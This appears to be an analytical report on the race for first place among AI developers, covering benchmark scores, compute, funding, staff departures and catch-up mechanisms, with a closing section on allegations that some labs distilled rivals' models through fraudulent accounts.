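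GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in front in September. According to Lee, it scored 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research and large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The newsletter Latent Space called Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers. The perplexity record fits an explanation based on pre-training. Perplexity fell from about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to about 0.78 for Astra in September, a bigger improvement in two months than OpenAI had made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Codex. More compute is the obvious cause, but better data and training methods would also lower perplexity.

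Astra did not lead on every measure. Epoch also scores models separately on math and software engineering, using the same scale. Astra set a record of 170 in math. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, although OpenAI had announced Astra as the best model for software engineering to date. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, which used a different mix of tests.

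OpenAI was still weak in programming in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on SemiAnalysis' new benchmark but judged it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI had regained the overall lead but not the lead in coding, which it had concentrated on for most of a year.

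Astra was alone in first place on the ECI for only weeks. By October 23, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score. Still, OpenAI seems better placed to stay near the top than it was a year earlier. Parekh puts an unreleased internal model at about 0.73 in log-perplexity, already below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol now does about as well as September's Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

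### Anthropic

Anthropic was clearly behind through 2023. Claude 2, released in July, scored 119.5, almost seven points below GPT-4. Claude 2.1, released in November, scored slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. The most likely reason for the gap with GPT-4 is compute. Epoch roughly estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 2 with less than a fifth of the operations OpenAI used for GPT-4.

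Claude 3 Opus scored eight points higher than Claude 2.1, released three months earlier, and passed GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed GPT-4o in June 2024, and this time Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute is somewhat above GPT-4's. Anthropic's best stretch of the period ended when OpenAI released o1-mini.

It then went 635 days without first place. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, five months after o1-mini, and scored less than a point below o1. That looked like a quick recovery, but Google and then OpenAI moved ahead again within weeks. Over the next 15 months Anthropic kept releasing models that came close without leading:

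| Model | Released | Score | Gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 143.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 150.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 155.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 155.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 157.7 | 4.0 |

Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the lead on the index. It scored a tenth of a point less than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader that morning, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. The gap was so small that, for practical purposes, Opus 4.6 was at the front, even though it never led the index.

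Fable 5 appeared on June 9, 12 days after Opus 4.8, and scored almost five points higher. The Opus line had gained less than three points in the four months before that. Anthropic regained the lead with this new line of models, which it describes as built for the hardest technical problems.

Anthropic's weak period came immediately afterwards and barely shows on the ECI. In Epoch's September data, Fable 5 was still first, and Claude Opus 5, from July, was within a point of it. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the third quarter as a rough patch for the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems over data retention, and that Astra then impressed people. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the same months.

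Mowshowitz is reporting a mood among heavy users, not a measurement, and he also mentions that customers may simply use less AI in summer. The mood is still worth taking seriously even though it conflicts with the index, because paying customers care about annoying habits, slowness and terms that keep them from using the best model, and none of these lowers a benchmark score.

Anthropic's recovery took about ten weeks. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, Opus 5.5 was level with Astra by late October, and Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. The index does not measure some of what changed in Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model produces text up to 30% faster than its predecessor, costs less, and communicates more clearly. The company also reports that it turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer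 can check in 30 hours.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the model no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but worth using for hard, complex or long tasks.

Since then nobody has had a clear lead. In late November, Parekh scored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI equally, at about 174 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The difference is even harder to find on real work. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as drafting short research articles and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied, although Astra was three points ahead on the ECI at the time. Hong (2026) tested the newer pair on Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and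 found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### What the recoveries had in common

All three companies had compute in place or on order before they needed it. A large data center takes longer to build than most of these gaps lasted, so a developer that started buying chips when it lost the lead would have got them too late. OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, two months before Google first passed it and 20 months before Astra. Google already had its own chips and data centers in 2022. Anthropic shows the disadvantage of lacking compute, since it trailed in 2023 with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute and caught up once it had more.

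Compute alone was not enough, however. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for both models, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher.

Each company also had enough researchers and engineers to work on several models at once. Between December 11, 2025 and July 9, 2026, OpenAI released 13 models that Epoch has scored, Anthropic six and Google five. With that many in progress, a developer can replace a disappointing release within weeks. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 at the top of its range in four weeks, and Anthropic followed Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in less than two weeks. A company that trains one big model a year would have had to wait about a year to replace GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.8.

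Money gave these developers time to recover. Google could pay for two poor years out of its parent's profits. Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a slow quarter did not threaten its next model. OpenAI had the least financial room. Axios reported in April that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI raised more money and released Astra five months later, but it might have had more trouble than the other two financing a longer period behind.

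These developers recovered in different ways. OpenAI's big recovery in 2024 came from a new training method, and its recovery in 2026 seems to have come largely from better pre-training. Google reorganized, then adopted a method that OpenAI had already shown to work. Anthropic adopted the same method and later started a new line of models.

Reasoning models offer the closest thing here to a fair comparison between Google and Anthropic, because OpenAI's o1-mini set both companies back on the same day. Google released its first reasoning model three months later, and Anthropic released its first after five. Google then took another three months to pass OpenAI, and Anthropic took more than 15. Anthropic may have taken longer because it put more of its effort into programming, which is only one of many skills in a general index. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 still scored three points higher on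 software engineering than on the general index.

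## Late entrants and developers that fell out of the front group

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all come back after losing the lead, but catching up is harder than it looks from those three alone. At least thirteen other companies have built large general-purpose models since 2022, and none has held the sole lead on the ECI. A few came within a point or two of the leader and dropped back. Others have stayed months behind for years, and several stopped trying to build the best general model.

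### Meta

Meta's best period before 2026 was the summer of 2024. In July it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 129.0 in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, led with 130.0. A few scores in the June data differ by about two points from the September data. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

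Llama 4 came out less than nine months later, in April 2025. Its stronger version, Maverick, scored 133.0, 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had passed 133.0 almost seven months earlier. The high Chatbot Arena rating in Meta's announcement belonged to a special chat version that people could not download. Meta said it was still training a much larger model, Behemoth, which it never released.

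Maverick's result was probably weak because, unlike DeepSeek's R1, it was not a reasoning model. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it had used for Llama 3.1 405B. That can't be the main reason for the weak result, because R1 was trained with a similar amount and had scored almost seven points higher ten weeks earlier.

Meta then rebuilt its AI group. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also offered very large pay packages to recruit researchers from rivals. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of a "ground-up overhaul" to August 2025.

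Meta's laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 154.6, against 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta's lag had shrunk from nearly seven months to about four, counted from the release of the first model to score at least as high. The gap in points doubled two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed in October. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Meta trained them in a new data center, Prometheus, which draws about a gigawatt of power, and started from a larger pre-trained model. To find out whether the larger model helped, Meta's researchers compared scores on tasks they had and had not targeted in post-training. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend from an earlier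 Muse model predicted. Meta chose the tasks, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test.

Outside tests put Meta close to the front. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Only subscribers to Meta's coding tool could use that model. The ordinary Muse Wonder, which Meta sells through its API, scored 44 in November, after the index had changed, two points below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

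Meta may be stronger in cheap models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that the small Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. Ember was weak on knowledge, declining to answer 64% of the questions on a factual test and getting only 21% right.

Meta has returned to the front group but has not reached first place. The return took 14 months, a new research staff and a gigawatt data center, and few companies could afford to do the same.

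### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals started, and it caught up in two years. Grok 3, announced in February 2025, scored 139.1, less than four points below o1. In July, Grok 4 scored 147.1, the same as o3, then the top model. No other late entrant has come as close to first place.

xAI relied on huge amounts of compute. Epoch estimates that it trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. R1 had come out four weeks earlier and scored slightly higher, at 139.7.

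How far xAI has fallen since depends on which model is counted. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, nine points below GPT-5.4 Pro and only two points above the nine-month-old Grok 4. But Grok 4.20 had scored 154.3 in February, within two points of the leader at the time and about four points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Grok 4.20's 90% interval is unusually wide, from 149 to 161, so the true drop from it to Grok 4.3 Beta may be small or nonexistent. Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

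xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and three months later SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had failed to make one of its data centers, Colossus 1, work for Grok. The plan had been to train on three sites as a single cluster. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, explains the trouble. Colossus 1 is more than 16 kilometers from the other two sites, and the aging network between them added delays. It also contains several generations of Nvidia chips. In a training run the chips have to stay in step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones and the whole cluster runs at close to the speed of its oldest hardware.

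SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator confirms the rental and describes it as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can leave with three months' notice. The agreement also covers capacity in Colossus 2, so SpaceX is renting out more than the site where it had trouble.

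Google signed a similar contract in June for $920 million a month. The rentals eased a shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic had been restricting its subscribers' use at busy hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

SpaceX's AI revenue was $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost all of it from renting out chips, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the same quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that its computing capacity had grown to 1.4 gigawatts, from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier.

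While xAI's compute more than tripled, its research staff shrank. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) reports that eight co-founders had left. By mid-May 2026 fewer than five people worked on pre-training, down from more than 20 a year before. The coding project had gone through at least four leaders in a few months, and someone had accidentally deleted important training data. The departures may help explain xAI's weak models, but the weak models probably also caused some of the departures, since researchers leave companies that are already behind.

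SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, has said the company has not given up on Grok, and Musk has said he may need to take the rented capacity back. But in November SpaceX laid off about 60 people from its image and video team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

The leading Chinese developers have had much less compute than xAI, partly because the US restricts exports of the best Nvidia chips to China. Epoch has estimated the training compute of some of their models. The last column compares each model with the leader on its release date.

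| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.4 | 6.7 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 141.0 | 9.0 |
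| Z.ai GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 143.8 | 10.9 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.0 | 2.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.2 | 5.8 |

OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Every model here except Qwen3-Max took less than half of that and scored at least 13 points higher than GPT-4. These estimates cover the training of the model itself, not failed experiments. Some developers also saved compute through distillation, training on the outputs of stronger models.

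DeepSeek came close to the front group early on and then lost ground. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, DeepSeek's R1 paper reported a score of 79.8% on a well-known mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1, and slightly higher scores than o1 on two other tests. R1 was still behind on the ECI, which draws on many more tests. DeepSeek released V4-Pro 15 months later, with nearly three times the compute, and it was almost 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released the day before.

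Moonshot has since replaced DeepSeek as the strongest Chinese developer. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), compared with about one trillion for Kimi K2. Z.ai has stayed roughly the same distance behind the leader, trailing by 9.0 points with GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and by 8.6 points with GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

As of mid-2026, Chinese models had reached the top five of Chatbot Arena, but none had taken first place and held it. Their scores may also overstate their usefulness. SemiAnalysis argues that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

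Alibaba no longer publishes the weights of its best models. Qwen3-Max was available only through Alibaba's API, although it scored no higher than the open-weight Qwen3-235B from two months earlier. Withholding the weights made more commercial sense by May 2026, when Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, the highest of any Chinese model in Epoch's June data. Meta, whose Llama models were open-weight, has also kept its main Muse models closed, though it has published the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and told Fried that it remains committed to open source.

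The likely reason is that developers may earn nothing when other companies host their open-weight models. Fireworks, an American company that hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Alibaba has more to lose than most developers because it owns a cloud business. Customers who want a closed Qwen model have to buy access from Alibaba.

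For a small company, open weights are a cheap way to become known abroad, which may be why Moonshot and Z.ai still publish theirs.

### Startups that left the race or narrowed their aims

Three well-funded American startups effectively ended as competitors within five months of 2024, each time after a larger company hired its founders.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build Pi, a friendly personal assistant. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Two weeks later Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses. A good model was not enough to keep Inflection in the race, since Pi had few paying customers and the next model would have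 cost far more.

Adept set out to build agents that operate ordinary software, years before such agents worked well. It had raised about $415 million by the time Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team in June 2024. Adept said that training its own large models would have required devoting much of its attention to fundraising. It kept its agent products and dropped its plan to train ever-larger models.

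Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on LaMDA at Google before leaving in 2021. Their app, in which people talk to invented characters, attracted millions of users. In August 2024 Google rehired both men and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to the company's technology. Character.AI kept the app but dropped out of the front group and began to rely more on other companies' models. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini and contributed to Google's recovery.

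The French company Mistral stayed independent but fell behind. Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 in July 2024, 2.5 points below the leader, and Epoch estimates that Mistral trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4. By May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 was almost 12 points behind o3. Mistral now sells mainly to European companies and governments that want a European supplier or want to run models on their own machines. Despite falling behind, it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment.

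Cohere, in Toronto, chose a similar business earlier. Aidan Gomez, one of the researchers behind the transformer, co-founded it in 2019. Its models search company documents and automate office work, and customers can run them on their own servers. Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two graphics chips to run. Cohere has not tried to match OpenAI's spending, so it is hard to call the company a failed challenger.

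### Amazon and Microsoft

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has had the top model, although both could have outspent almost every other developer. By Tunguz's count, each put about $80 billion into AI and cloud infrastructure in 2025, more than six times what SpaceX spent on AI.

Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024 and promoted them mainly as cheaper than comparable models. Two years later, its open-weight model Ergo was still about six months behind the leading closed models, according to Raschka's figures.

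Microsoft did better with small models than with large ones. Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored 131.0, about the same as xAI's Grok-2, with an estimated 9 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of what Grok-2 used. MAI-1-preview, the first large model from Suleyman's new team at Microsoft, appeared in August 2025 and was not among the leaders.

Amazon and Microsoft had less reason to try hard because each already had a leading model to sell, Amazon from Anthropic and Microsoft from OpenAI, which it partly owns. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people across most work. A gap in capability that might have ruined Inflection did little harm to Amazon and Microsoft.

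### All the cases together

The compute column shows the largest training run, in operations, that has an estimate in Epoch's June data. A dash means there is no estimate.

| Developer | Compute | Funding | Notable staff losses | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Investors and sales | Chief scientist and technology chief, 2024 | Regained first place five times |
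| Google | 2.3 × 10²⁴ (a small open-weight model, not Gemini) | Parent's profits | Character.AI's founders, who returned | Regained first place once |
| Anthropic | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Investors and sales | Few | Regained first place twice |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Advertising profits | Some Llama researchers, who founded Mistral in 2023 | Fell back, then rejoined the front group |
| xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | SpaceX | Eight co-founders and most of the pre-training team | Drew level once, then fell back |
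| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Hedge fund | Little is public | Came close, then fell back |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Venture investors | Little is public | Two to three months behind |
| Z.ai | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Public shareholders | Little is public | Further behind, roughly keeping up |
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Parent's profits | Head of the Qwen models, 2026 | Close behind, best models now closed |
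| Mistral | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Investors | Few | Fell back, sells to European buyers |
| Inflection | About 10²⁵ (its own figure) | Investors | Two founders and most staff | Left the race |
| Adept | – | Investors | Chief executive and much of the team | Left the race |
| Character.AI | – | Investors | Both founders | Kept its app, uses others' models |
| Cohere | – | Investors | Few | Specialized in business software |
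| Amazon | – | Parent's profits | Little is public | About six months behind |
| Microsoft | 9.3 × 10²³ | Parent's profits | Little is public | Mostly small models |

The sixteen cases rule out some simple theories. Money and chips don't guarantee a place in the front group, since xAI, Amazon and Microsoft had plenty of both. A developer doesn't need the most compute to match a given score, as R1 and Grok 3 showed. Losing well-known people doesn't always push a developer out of the front group either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its technology chief, Mira Murati, both left in 2024, the year OpenAI regained the lead with its first reasoning models. Inflection and xAI lost whole teams, which may be a different kind of loss.

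The table can't establish how likely a follower is to reach first place. None of the thirteen developers outside the top three has done so, but even if these were independent attempts with equal chances, each could have had up to about a 21% chance of success at the usual 95% confidence level. The attempts are far from independent, because the same researchers, investors and data centers appear in several rows. Compute is also partly a result of success, since investors give more money to developers whose models are doing well.

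The verdicts also depend on the date. In April 2025 Meta would have counted as having dropped out, but a year later it was about three points from the top. The list also leaves out less prominent developers such as 01.AI in China and the American data company Databricks, which both published large open-weight models in the spring of 2024 and then turned to other work. Including them would lower the share of developers that recovered.

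## Why followers can catch up

Most followers have far less compute than the leaders, yet several are only months behind, mainly because reaching a capability takes much less compute once another developer has reached it. The time a follower saves this way depends on how much less compute it has and how fast the leader is improving.

### From compute to months

A developer's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Doubling the number of chips doubles it, and so does finding a way to train an equally good model with half the operations. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that the leader's grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower's lag, τ, is the time the leader took to grow by a factor of *R*:

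e^(gτ) = R, so τ = ln R / g

In an illustrative case, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so *g* is ln 10, or 2.30. The leader has three times as much effective compute as the follower, so ln *R* is 1.10. The lag is then 1.10 / 2.30 = 0.48 years, or 5.7 months.

If the follower also grows tenfold a year, *R* stays at 3 and the lag stays at 5.7 months. If it grows only sevenfold, *R* rises to 4.3 after a year and the lag to 7.6 months. To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader. With fifteenfold growth, *R* would fall to 2 after a year and the lag to 3.6 months.

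A follower's lag in time is proportional to the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so even a large advantage puts the follower only a short time behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is one year behind, and a follower with a hundredth is two years behind.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the lag, which is backward-looking, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking gap is ln *R* divided by the follower's own growth rate. The follower that grows sevenfold a year is 5.7 months behind today but needs 6.8 months to reach the leader's current level.

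An improvement that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves *R* unchanged, so the mechanisms below matter only to the extent that they help followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to several of them.

### Copying methods

SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which a leading developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. The firm measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the era of reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the era of coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

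SemiAnalysis concludes that the time followers take to catch up halves with each era. There have been only three eras, though, and if the latest is timed from GPT-5.2, the reduction is closer to 30%. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. For example, Claude Fable 5 had already been out for a week when GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2.

Some of what followers copy is public. DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs. Leaders read those papers too, so publication doesn't clearly favor followers.

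Leading developers reveal less, but competitors can learn from even a bare announcement that something can be done. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one had. Its best example is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

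Followers also caught up quickly on reasoning models. Epoch reports a rumor that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumor is true, Anthropic probably spent most of the five months between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on scaling up and testing. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to get near the best open-weight models, and that some began building large models only after DeepSeek's success.

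Copying still takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a new model. That might take three months, during which the leader would keep improving. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. As a rough guide, it cites a study of ordinary companies in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%.

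### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Mistral got a fast start because its founders had worked on large models at Meta and Google DeepMind. But researchers also move to the leaders, which can pay more. Epoch puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

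Staff movement spreads methods quickly among the American companies, many of which are a short drive apart, but helps developers in China less. On balance, it may even help the leaders.

### Falling cost of a fixed capability

A follower can also wait until a capability takes less compute to reach. The most common estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach each capability level.

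The two estimates imply very different catch-up times for a follower whose compute is fixed at a tenth of what the leader used. It would reach the leader's old level after 25 months if the compute required fell threefold a year, ten months if it fell 16-fold, and just under seven if it fell 60-fold.

The high figure is probably too high. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objected that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost, because reasoning models also use a lot of compute each time they answer. A cheap model may also owe some of its ability to training on the outputs of a more expensive one, whose cost the calculation leaves out. The threefold figure is also doubtful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates near threefold measure different things. One of them tracks the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because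 developers distill their big models into small ones.

A comparison of two models suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by more than threefold a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, and scored less than two points lower on the ECI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Threefold yearly gains would explain a factor of only 1.7 over that time, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so some of that remainder may be error, but probably not all of it.

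Ordinary buyers also benefit from the falling cost. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

### Chips and open weights

Nvidia sells its newest chips to almost any company that can pay for them, except where US export rules forbid it. A late entrant like xAI can therefore get more computing per dollar than the leader did when it trained its earlier models.

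Chinese developers have a harder time catching up. DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release significantly, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia's chips because Chinese companies still have older ones and the export rules haven't kept all the others out. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad through cloud providers. DeepSeek's own report on V4 puts the model three to six months behind the best ones. On the ECI, the gap was closer to eight and a half months, since V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

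A developer can skip much of the cost of pre-training by starting from an open-weight model and training it further. This quickly brings the developer to about the level of the open-weight model, but competitors can download the same weights, so passing them depends on what the developer adds.

Developers can also use open-weight models to help train their own. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by Sequoia, reports that the American startup Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, Inkling, and then began post-training with examples generated by Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this use of their models. Sequoia is a venture capital firm with a stake in this debate, but the licensing terms do differ.

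A developer that has the teacher model's weights can also use a stronger form of distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on every token the student writes, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report by Alibaba's Qwen team that this form of distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A developer can use it with its own models or open-weight ones, but not through a closed model's API, which doesn't provide the probabilities the method needs.

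### What developers have accused each other of

Distillation now usually means sending many prompts to a stronger model, collecting the answers and training another model to predict them. Developers routinely do this legitimately with their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of tricking its API into revealing hidden reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic sent US lawmakers a letter about Alibaba, Lawfare reported. In September, Anthropic raised the number of accused companies to seven, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation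 Attacks* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) summarizes accusations that three US security agencies published the same month.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
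| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges, possibly including those in the June letter |
| September 2026 | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since 2024 |

Anthropic also said that some of the companies collected the data by feeding Claude conversations between users and the companies' own models, secretly passing customers' requests on to Claude, or buying transcripts from resellers.

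Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* converts the February figures into tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training examples totaled 20 billion, so this was enough to improve post-training noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same rate.

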